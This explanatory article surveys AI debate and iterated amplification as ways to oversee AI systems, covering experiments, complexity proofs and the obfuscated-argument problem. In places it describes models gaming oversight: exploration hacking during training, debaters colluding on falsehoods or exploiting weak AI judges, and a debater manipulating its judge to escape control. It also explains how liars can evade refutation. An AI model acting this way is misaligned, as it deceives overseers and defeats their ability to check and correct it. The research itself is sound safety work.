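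Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his plan didn't depend on it. The team is always stronger than the model it is training, so it can inspect that model's reasoning and search for situations where it would behave badly. According to the *FAQ*, the team would do this thoroughly but only on random occasions, like a tax audit, with severe penalties for any deception. The model would also learn to ask whenever it was unsure what its overseers would approve of. Christiano hoped this caution would reinforce itself from round to round. Yudkowsky thought deference was unnatural for a highly intelligent system and would be hard to preserve.

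The audits require understandable and truthful accounts of a model's reasoning, and the *FAQ* calls getting them a major open problem. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if this kind of oversight or sufficient reliability proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

Later experiments that repeatedly trained models on their own outputs suggest that the worry about drift is reasonable, although they included no audits and no person who splits questions. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found that traits such as sycophancy usually persisted or faded over the rounds. Some traits grew reliably when each round continued training the previous model to prefer its own recent outputs, but mostly not when each round restarted from the original model. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*,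 Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models to answer as they would have if a harmless remark had accompanied the request. On some sets of requests, the models gradually stopped refusing harmful requests.

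## The 2018 method of debate

Iterated amplification relies on a person to think of the right subquestions. If nobody asks whether a proposed metro tunnel might flood, the answer won't take flooding into account. In debate, a second model looks for weak points in the first model's answer and is rewarded for winning. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and in theory the two methods can handle much the same problems.

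### The rules of the game

There are two debaters, here called Alice and Bob, and a human judge.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries only to win.

The judge follows a plain instruction, such as to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing".

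Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first answer and sure of Alaska after Alice's objection. A debate should therefore continue until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind and resigns, even if the judge feels sure before then.

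Alice is not allowed to respond to the news about passports by switching to Hawaii. Even if Hawaii is the best choice, proposing it concedes that Alaska was not, so she loses. The rule makes sense for training because a policy that loses whenever its opponent can name a better destination is pushed to start with the best one. It would be absurd for friends planning a trip, since it punishes people for learning something.

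Both debaters can give the same answer, such as Bali, and compete to support it better, so neither has to defend a falsehood. A debater can also say that the question has no clear answer, for instance because Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. The debater then has to defend that claim against the opponent, because otherwise "nobody knows" would be a safe answer to every question.

### Why the judge can read one debate out of a million

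A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover beaches, prices, the weather in each month, and every reply to every point. If there were ten sensible options for each statement, there would be a million possible debates of six statements, and the judge reads only one of them.

The single line of argument the judge sees is informative because both debaters are trying to win. If Alice had a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have done better to raise it. So when Bob answers the passport objection, the judge has some reason to think he could have answered the others too. Similarly, one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better, even though they never played out the alternatives. The inference depends on the debaters' skill. If Alice overlooks a fatal objection to Bali, Bob's win shows very little.

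Some arguments look too long to debate this way because each step builds on the one before. Irving and colleagues suggest repeatedly cutting them in half. If Bob's argument has 1,000 steps, he states what he has established after 500, and Alice says which half contains the mistake. After about ten rounds, a single step is left for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues prove a mathematical version of this result: an idealized debate can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE.

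For debates to stay short, a debater must be able to win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. In competitive debating, by contrast, teams lose marks for leaving an argument unanswered. Judges may find the rule hard to apply. If Bob makes a moving argument and a minor, misleading one, and Alice exposes the second, Bob should lose, but the judge may still be thinking about the first. The rule is also awkward when a case consists of many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

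### "It is harder to lie than to refute a lie"

The method rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings. The reasoning is that a false answer has to fit every fact the opponent might bring up, so the liar has to keep making things up.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some support, since the language models in that study were most persuasive when they defended positions they believed. This result is weaker than the claim, because a model can argue better for what it believes and still tell some lies that no opponent manages to refute.

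If lying is harder, Irving and colleagues hope that both debaters tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium of the game, meaning any pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own. They also hope that self-play can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting models are about as capable as models trained without any safety measures. These hopes can fail separately. For example, honesty might be the best strategy in a game that no training procedure learns to play well.

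Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list what a developer would have to show before relying on the method. The model must have learned to debate well, debating well must make it mostly honest, it must stay that way during use, and a few errors must not cause serious harm in the setting where it is used. They don't think anyone can make a strong case for all four yet. One obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some strong moves during training so that training never reinforces them. If both debaters avoided the same counterarguments, the judge would never learn that they existed.

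### After training, only the first answer

Debate is a way to train a model. After training, the model answers questions without a debate, so a user who asks where to go on holiday gets the name of a place and no argument about passports. This works if rewarding the model for winning debates has taught it to open with answers that survive attack. The model could still run a debate internally to improve a difficult answer.

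Buhl and colleagues propose to keep running some debates and to continue training while the model is in use, because a model that was honest on its training questions may become less honest as the questions change.

### Handwritten digits, seen a few pixels at a time

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018. Quanta Magazine points out that this was before GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Irving and colleagues therefore tested the game without words, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the four or six pixels they revealed, all of which had to come from the pen stroke.

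The judge was a small neural network. The researchers trained it in advance to recognize digits from a few random stroke pixels, then froze it. Training it further during the debates would have required the correct labels, which debate is meant to do without.

One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels, and the debater whose digit the judge rated more likely won. Suppose the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which looks much the same in both digits. The honest debater then reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no stroke.

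The debaters were untrained search programs. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method also used by Go programs. Before each move, a debater tried 10,000 continuations, checking how the judge would rate each result and trying moves more often if they had worked well so far. Both debaters could therefore probe the judge's weaknesses directly.

| Pixels shown | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar free to change the lie | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
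|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures are the share of images on which the honest debater won, averaged over going first and going second. In the last column, the liar had to name a digit before either debater revealed a pixel. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a loss for the honest debater if any lie succeeded. In the second-to-last column, the liar named no digit and won if the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong.

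Commitment makes a large difference because the honest debater then knows which lie to refute. If the liar has committed to 6, the honest debater can use three pixels to rule out only a 6, but without a commitment the debater has to use them to steer the judge away from all nine wrong digits. The uncommitted game is the closer comparison with random pixels, since in both cases the judge picks from ten digits after seeing one set of pixels. Debate without commitment raised accuracy over random pixels by 15 percentage points with six pixels and 11.5 with four. Most of the further improvement in the committed game comes from letting the honest debater choose different evidence against each lie. Irving and colleagues regard the committed version as closer to the game they intend, because debaters in that game state their answers first.

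The order of play also mattered more without commitment. The honest debater won 51.0% of four-pixel games when going first and 68.4% when going second, compared with 83.8% and 86.7% with commitment. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose this gap as a warning sign, because a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if swapping the order changes the result a great deal.

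Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. This is probably because debaters could reveal only stroke pixels, and the best way to show that a 5 is not an 8 is to reveal an empty spot where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it did not show how much the opponent contributed. A 2026 forum post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, adds a comparison with consultancy, in which one program picks a label and shows the judge whatever best supports it. The judge saw four of an image's 36 patches. With a frozen judge and programs playing at full strength, the answer the first debater committed to was right 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than the consultant's across six sets of images. But debate was never more than 2.9 points better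 than averaging the frozen judge's predictions over random patches. When the judge kept learning from the games, with access to the correct labels, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. On handwritten digits, the consultant's answers were then right 94.4% of the time and the best debate's 94.1%.

According to the post, the opponent mostly kept the other program from choosing rare sets of patches that fool the judge. That would still be valuable with human judges, because nobody can retrain them on the correct answers to questions that have no answer key. The result may also be specific to images. A few random patches of a digit give a lot of information about it, but a few random lines from a book are rarely enough to answer a question about the book.

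### Adding words

Language could either help or hurt the honest side in a debate. It might hurt because debaters can make false statements, whereas in the pixel game they can only reveal true pixels. Kovařík and Carey analyse a mathematical version of that game, where debaters can only reveal true facts and the judge updates correctly on each one. If the answer depends on no more facts than a debater has turns, the best play leads to the truth, since one debater can reveal everything that matters. If it depends on even one more fact, the outcome can be completely wrong.

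For example, suppose a bridge is safe only if all ten of its cables are sound. This bridge is safe, but each debater has only five turns. The honest debater reveals five sound cables, and the liar describes the paintwork, which is irrelevant. A judge who thinks each unseen cable is as likely to be broken as sound will still put the chance that the bridge is safe at 1 in 32. On some questions, the liar can also stall by revealing a fact that looks damaging until the honest debater uses a turn to explain it.

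If the debaters could use language, the honest one could say that all ten cables are sound and challenge the liar to name a broken one. Kovařík and Carey think that general claims like this, and rules that hold debaters to what they have said, are probably critical for debate to work.

People at OpenAI tried such a game informally. Two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge can't see. They can say anything, but each may show the judge only one pixel. Alice says, truthfully, that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob is arguing that the animal is a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing details until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. One pixel each is usually enough, because a debater who doesn't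 reveal a pixel to refute a false claim about its colour has in effect accepted the claim.

The honest side tended to win, but Irving and colleagues published no win rates. They usually limited how quickly the judge could ask for information, to give the liar time to invent a detailed story. They acknowledged that someone could accept that debate works for cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

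### What its designers thought could go wrong

Judges may be prone to what psychologists call belief bias, the tendency of people to accept an argument if they already like its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, teaching people to judge better, or at least finding out which questions people can't judge. Researchers can test for this problem without advanced AI by picking questions on which people are prone to bias and seeing whether a longer debate makes them less biased. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argues more generally that only experiments with people can settle such matters.

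A debate may also be too hard to follow. In a dispute over a very long proof, Alice has to say where the *first* mistake is, which stops her from rejecting one step after another until the judge gives up. But a judge might understand any three consecutive statements of a hundred-statement debate and still lose track of the whole. Whether this is dangerous depends on how the debate fails. Irving and colleagues would accept an honest admission of ignorance, while "successful lies could be disastrous". Asking for the judge's opinion after every statement is an easy way to measure part of the problem. If the last few statements still change the judge's mind, the debate has not settled the question, but a judge whose opinion has stopped changing can still be wrong.

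People can also only partly check whether debaters admit ignorance when they should. If debaters do it constantly, the method will obviously be useless, but nobody will notice if they do it too rarely and no opponent can show this to the judge.

Debate may produce weaker models, because a model uses some of its capacity for arguing, or it may require too many resources. Irving and colleagues note that it takes more computation than training a model to answer directly. It also needs human judgments, so it may not keep up with self-play in a simulated world that runs without human input. They reply that other methods also train extra networks that nobody uses afterwards. Developers can measure these disadvantages by training comparable models with and without debate.

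During training, the debaters might cycle between honesty and lying. Once both learn to be honest, they no longer meet lies and could forget how to expose them, so one of them could start lying again and win for a while. Training against a pool of older opponents can help. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool, though later versions managed without one. No theory guarantees that self-play will stabilize, but researchers can watch for these cycles during training.

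Even a stable policy will only approximate the best play. Irving and colleagues hope that its mistakes would be missed arguments rather than attempts to mislead, but they admit that this is "far from a solid argument". A losing debater may have reason to gamble on a misleading statement, just as a Go player who is behind may start a large fight. Judges could discourage this by giving graded scores instead of a simple win or loss, but grading would be more work for them.

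The most unsettling objection is that debate trains very capable systems to be convincing, which sounds like training them to deceive. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both are honest. But they had no definition of honesty that would let them do this, and two debaters with a shared reward could agree on a consistent set of falsehoods. They concluded that keeping the debaters opposed was safer, and noted that ordinary reinforcement learning carries the same risk.

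In the worst case, a debater manipulates the judge into doing something dangerous. "AI Safety via Debate" considers it unlikely that one short sentence could achieve this, so if statements are short, the opponent has time to point out the attempt and win. Early attempts might show up in the results, for example if whoever speaks first suddenly starts winning every debate. That would not help if the first successful manipulation let the system escape control, and nobody can safely test whether it would.

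Milder forms of the problem can be tested. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes earlier training runs in which debaters learned to exploit a weaker AI judge. It also cites evidence from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) that debate training leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI judge's ratings.

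## Proofs of what debate can decide and at what cost

The formal case for debate comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Deciding whether a number is prime is in P. The class NP contains the problems where a computer can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given the right evidence. For example, finding a route that visits 500 cities in under 10,000 kilometres may take a very long time, but a computer can check a proposed route just by adding up the distances.

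PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A typical example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. No short piece of evidence seems to settle this, because a first move is good only if the player has a good answer to every reply, and to every reply after that. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most researchers believe that each class is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

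### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time program and ask which problems it can supervise. A judge that answers questions directly can teach a model to solve problems in P, and one that only checks answers the model has found can supervise problems in NP. They prove that judging debates extends this to PSPACE. For every problem in that class, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer.

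The proof is short because a textbook result does most of the work. It turns any PSPACE question q into a statement of the form

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

In words, there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, for which the program H accepts. Alice chooses the "there is" values, Bob chooses the "for every" values, and the judge runs H at the end. Alice can win whatever Bob says if the statement is true, and Bob can win whatever Alice says if it is false.

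The halving trick from the previous section shows why limited memory matters. A computer with 100 bits of memory can be in at most 2¹⁰⁰ different states, so it either finishes within that many steps or loops forever. Alice states what the memory holds at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the computation he disputes. After 100 halvings, only one step is left to check, even if the computation had about 10³⁰ steps.

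### Counting primes by arguing

Suppose the question is how many primes are below 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. In each round she has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half that contains the lie.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice divides her claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7 and 3 in 8–15 |
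| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 2 in 8–11 and 1 in 12–15 |
| 8–11 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 8–9 and 1 in 10–11 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 0 | 8 is not prime and 9 is |

The judge checks 9, finds that it is 3 × 3, and rules for Bob. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but her two numbers must add up to her previous claim, so at least one of them is always false. Doubling the range adds only one round, so for all numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, the judge would do a hundred additions and check a single number.

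Bob has a much harder job, because he has to count primes himself to know which half contains the lie. If he guessed, he might have only a 1 in 16 chance of following the lie to the end, no better than checking one number at random. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity classes "analogies only" and don't expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude, more modestly, that the limit could in principle be the models' ability rather than the supervisor's.

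A theorem from 1992 shows that a judge can also settle every problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted machine instead of two debaters. But *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this result needs an exact mathematical description of the computation. It fails if some steps consist of asking a person, whose judgment is a black box that one can question but not see inside. The debate theorem still holds in that case, because the judge only has to answer the question at the end.

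Chen and colleagues show that one machine is enough in some cases, even with a black box. If the final answer would stay the same with up to 1% of the human judgments wrong, the judge needs on the order of 100 spot checks. If the answer depends on every judgment being right, spot checks are not enough, and a judge without an opponent to point out an error may have to check every judgment.

### The same class by way of recursion

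Irving and colleagues relate debate to iterated amplification through two equivalent definitions of PSPACE. It is the class of problems that a polynomially long game between two opponents can settle, and also the class that a polynomially deep recursion can solve by first answering smaller questions. A person using amplification to count the primes below 16 would ask one copy of the model about 0–7 and another about 8–15, then add the answers. Each copy would have learned its answer from the same procedure applied to smaller ranges.

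The main practical difference between amplification and debate is that a person, or a model imitating one, finds the useful subquestion in amplification, while an opponent finds it in debate. This hardly matters for primes, where anyone can think of cutting the range in half. It matters more when only a few of many possible subquestions are useful. Suppose there are 1,000 holiday destinations and the judge can reliably compare any two. A debate then needs only two statements, because Alice names a destination and loses if Bob can name a better one. Amplification needs something like a knockout tournament, ten levels deep.

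Irving and colleagues note that the gap closes if developers reward amplification's questioner for exposing inconsistencies in the answers, instead of training it to imitate people. Debaters could likewise start from examples of human statements. Amplification also gives feedback on each step, while debate gives it on the whole game, though designers could change that too. In their ordinary forms, both methods rely on lies being hard to defend, against an opponent in debate and a human questioner in amplification.

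### What the honest debater has to compute

Assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power is a problem for a safety method, because an honest debater without enough computing power may lose to a liar. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes this assumption for the honest debater. If a task takes T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more, on the order of T log T steps, and wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with T.

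Their simplest protocol drops the halving. Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. Suppose Alice drafts a 300-page contract with a justification for every clause. Training on the draft would normally require a lawyer to read all of it. With this protocol, the lawyer reads only the clause Bob picks, and Bob has a strong incentive to pick the worst one.

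Real human judgments vary, which creates a problem that the 2018 paper left open. If a process involves chance, Alice can choose the random outcome at each step so that every step looks plausible but the overall outcome is extremely improbable. In the 2023 protocol, Alice states a probability for each step, and the debaters then generate the random number together. Each chooses a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point, so if Alice chooses 0.7 and Bob chooses 0.6, the result is 0.3. As long as one of them chooses at random, the other can't control the result.

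The paper's example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

This version works well only if small errors in the individual probabilities can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. K measures how strongly these errors can affect the conclusion, and the number of human judgments grows with K². If K stays fixed, this number doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it may still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. The proof may well use far more judgments than necessary, and a computer-checked version has different constants.

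The method also covers fewer problems than the 2018 theorem. It needs an argument that people could have checked in full, given enough time, and the debater has to write all of it down. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this a significant sacrifice, because debaters who break a problem up as they go can skip most of the argument. But breaking it up lets a liar of ordinary ability produce obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither side can find.

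### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by debate query complexity, which is the fewest bits of the transcript and the original question that a judge can inspect and still be sure of the right verdict under optimal play.

They picture the problem as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob then gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. If the circuit has s gates, the judge reads log₂(s) bits to learn which gate Bob means, and three more for that gate's output and two inputs. The total is at most

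log₂(s) + 3

For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, the judge therefore needs to read at most 23 bits, even though Alice writes about a million.

The same method works on the judge's own procedure, since that is also a computation. Alice writes out how the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading only on the order of log n bits, for an input of n bits. The judge can't do much better, because someone who reads ℓ bits one after another has at most about 2^ℓ places to look. If the answer depends on all n bits of the input, ℓ must be at least log₂(n).

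The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity", which is too optimistic as a general figure. Twenty is roughly the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input, and the upper bound rises with the size of the circuit needed to compute the answer. By the same formula, a problem that needs a trillion gates could take 43 bits. That is still very few, but reading a bit is much simpler than making a human judgment. Checking a gate means looking up a rule that everyone agrees on, whereas deciding whether a study is flawed does not. The proof also returns to assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open how many queries questions about human values would need.

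### Arguments that don't hang on one detail

Another protocol lets debaters break up problems again without requiring Bob to know where the lie is. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that counts as true if most papers in a field correctly support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support her. If her overall claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a one in four chance of catching her. Sixteen independent tries would catch her about 99% of the time.

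If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single misreported paper could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If the argument has d levels, with each claim resting on further claims, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of tracing a lie to the lowest level. For ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 runs would catch a liar 99% of the time. Checking everything would require examining 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion.

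They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better on the same breakdown of a problem, so they call theirs instance-optimal. Honest play is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other does. The earlier prover-estimator protocol offers a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over questions.

The drawback is that some true claims lose. If exactly 50 of the 99 papers support a claim and Alice has no sturdier argument for it, she can't win by telling the truth. The same goes for a mathematical proof with 100 essential steps, which has a ρ of 100, and for counting primes, where a single error changes the total. The protocol suits questions where many pieces of evidence point the same way, which may include many questions in social science but few in mathematics.

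### Debaters who don't know the judge yet

All these proofs assume that the debaters already know how the judge will decide, but in training they have to learn this from the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this learning problem and finds that some of the reassuring results no longer hold.

In one of their examples, the first debater answers a single yes-or-no question and opens with one of two arguments. One argument is decisive and makes the judge rule correctly whatever the reply. After the other, the judge adopts whatever the second debater says. The first debater knows neither the right answer nor which argument is decisive, and changes course only after losing. This debater has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the weak argument. If the second debater happens to agree, the judge accepts the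 wrong answer and both debaters keep giving it forever.

If the aim is to limit worst-case losses, the second debater has no reason to object, because in the worst case it faces an argument that no reply can defeat. Lechner and colleagues fix this by not counting debates that the second debater could never have won, which lowers the expected number of mistakes to at most 1.5. Even with this fix, they construct another case in which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

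They suggest cooperative training deserves more attention. But their cooperating debaters share the aim of answering correctly, and a developer who could reward correct answers directly wouldn't need debate. The new result also doesn't remove the worry, raised in 2018, that debaters with a shared reward could agree on falsehoods.

The findings on wrong verdicts are harder to dismiss. For every d, there are problems where the best possible learner makes d mistakes with a faultless judge, but on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge gives k wrong verdicts. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. If d is 10, a judge who is wrong in 1% of rounds could leave the model wrong in roughly 10%, though the theorem gives the rate only up to a constant factor. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how closely real training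 resembles them.

### When truth-telling wins

Kovařík and Carey study debates whose length is limited by the judge's patience. In their game, each debater first names an answer between 0 and 1, then reveals true facts to the judge. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. They define a debate as truth-promoting if optimal debaters give only correct answers.

As the bridge with ten cables showed, this can fail as soon as the answer depends on one more fact than a debater has turns. Debate can also fail in a different way. Suppose a lamp is lit if an odd number of ten switches are on, and each debater has nine turns. Until the judge has seen all ten switches, the chance that the lamp is lit stays at one half, so the best answer for both debaters is "50%", which is never right. If the judge instead expects most switches to be off, each switch that turns out to be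 on moves the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other.

The judge gets much closer to the truth when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like answers from unconnected survey respondents. Their strengths add up on a logarithmic scale of odds. Suppose the evidence for a claim has strengths 3, 2 and 1, the evidence against has strengths 2 and 1, and the judge starts undecided. With two turns each, the debaters present their strongest evidence, and the judge ends at 5 − 3 = 2, or a probability of 88%. All the evidence together gives 6 − 3 = 3, or 95%. The error comes only from evidence the debaters had no time to present, and it doesn't matter who goes first. The judge can also stop early once the remaining evidence is too weak to change the winner.

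### What the proofs assume

Most of these results describe optimal play, which trained models will only approximate. In the prime-counting debate, Bob loses if he picks a truthful half even once, because everything Alice says from then on can be true. If he has a 99% chance of picking correctly in each round, he has only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred rounds without a mistake. As Chen and colleagues point out, debate also assumes that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful, and neither is guaranteed in practice.

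The judge must also be able to check at least part of the debate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) models debaters as opponents who want to persuade the judge and can say anything without penalty. It proves that, under these conditions, the judge does no better than without the debate. This result doesn't apply to the 2018 theorem, because each debate there ends in a claim that the judge can verify.

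That theorem lets the designer choose a suitable judge for each problem, but a human judge comes with fixed habits and beliefs, and a single wrong belief can make a false answer the best one to give. Many people would take 91 for a prime, although it is 7 × 13. Suppose the judge makes this mistake but is right about every other number, and the question is how many primes there are below 128. The answer is 31, but Alice can claim 32 and, each time the range is halved, put the extra prime in the half that contains 91. Her count for the other half is correct, so Bob can only challenge the half with 91, and when they reach that number the judge rules for Alice. If she had honestly said 31, Bob could have led the debate to 91 and won.

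The proofs that allow for an imperfect judge cover other kinds of error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow judgments to vary at random, but leave open what happens when the judge is wrong about some questions. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer, which helps with slips but not with mistakes that most people share.

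## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

When Alice splits a false claim in half, Bob has to know which half to attack. In the prime-counting debate, he could find out by counting the primes himself. People who tried debate on physics puzzles found that an honest debater often has no way to check like this, so Bob may be certain that an argument is wrong but unable to say where the flaw is.

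### Physics puzzles at OpenAI

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. Two debaters who understood a problem well argued before a judge who did not. One debater was honest and the other defended a wrong answer. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation. One puzzle is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate.

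At first, dishonest debaters did well by dodging questions and using vague words, and the team wrote new rules against both. A harder problem came up when Elizabeth Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could argue that pressure is lower where water flows faster (Bernoulli's principle) and that higher pressure makes water squirt farther, so the distances should differ. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't point to the bad step. A judge might still have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing, but debate is supposed to end in a ruling on one small claim, because judges can't be trusted to weigh two large arguments in a field they don't understand.

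Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when it is too long to search step by step and contains a few fatal flaws, but neither debater knows where they are. In *Debate update* (December 2020), they reported that they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying, and that they had no fix.

### One false claim among a hundred

Barnes and Christiano also describe a way to construct such arguments. To defend a false claim, F, Alice picks a related statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. If A is false, the second counts as true in logic, so only the first is false. Bob knows that F is false, but unless he also knows about A, he can't tell which assertion to attack. Alice can then split each assertion in the same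 way. After seven rounds she has 128 statements, only one of which is false.

Suppose an argument has 100 parts, all necessary and one false, and Bob must choose one part for the judge to check. If he can't tell which part is false, he picks it 1% of the time, so Alice wins 99% of these debates with a wrong answer. If she splits each part into 100 again and hides the falsehood equally well, his chance drops to 1 in 10,000. He could ask the judge to check every part, but debate was meant to spare the judge that work.

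The judge can't solve this by distrusting long arguments. Suppose all 100 parts are true and Bob is the liar. He can say exactly what an honest Bob would say, that one of the parts must be wrong but he doesn't know which. A judge who checks one part will find it correct every time if Alice is honest, and 99 times in 100 if she isn't.

The usual example in the literature is about prime numbers. A computer can quickly show that a number with hundreds of digits is not prime without finding its factors. Finding the factors can be so much harder that RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do it. Suppose both debaters have tested such a number and know that it isn't prime, but Alice has to argue that it is. She divides all the smaller numbers above 1 into 100 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but if he could reliably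 say which, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored the number.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, because Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so nobody having found a factor means little. They worried more about the physics arguments, because the honest ones looked much like the dishonest ones. They mapped out two honest arguments, and each had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. To rule for the honest side on one small claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it.

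### Why this threatens debate, and amplification too

The case for debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. With an obfuscated argument, lying takes little computation, but refuting the lie may take more than either debater has. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem only by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters would have shortcuts for finding the weak point in an enormous argument, but they later called this hope "overly optimistic". Without such shortcuts, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. For small arguments, they point out, the debaters could write everything down and let a model trained to imitate a human check each step. Doubly-efficient debate also relies on a fully written argument.

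They believe that many important decisions can't be justified in either of these ways. An experienced physicist may be right to feel 90% sure that one approach to a problem will work and another won't, yet be unable to write an argument for this that a layperson could check.

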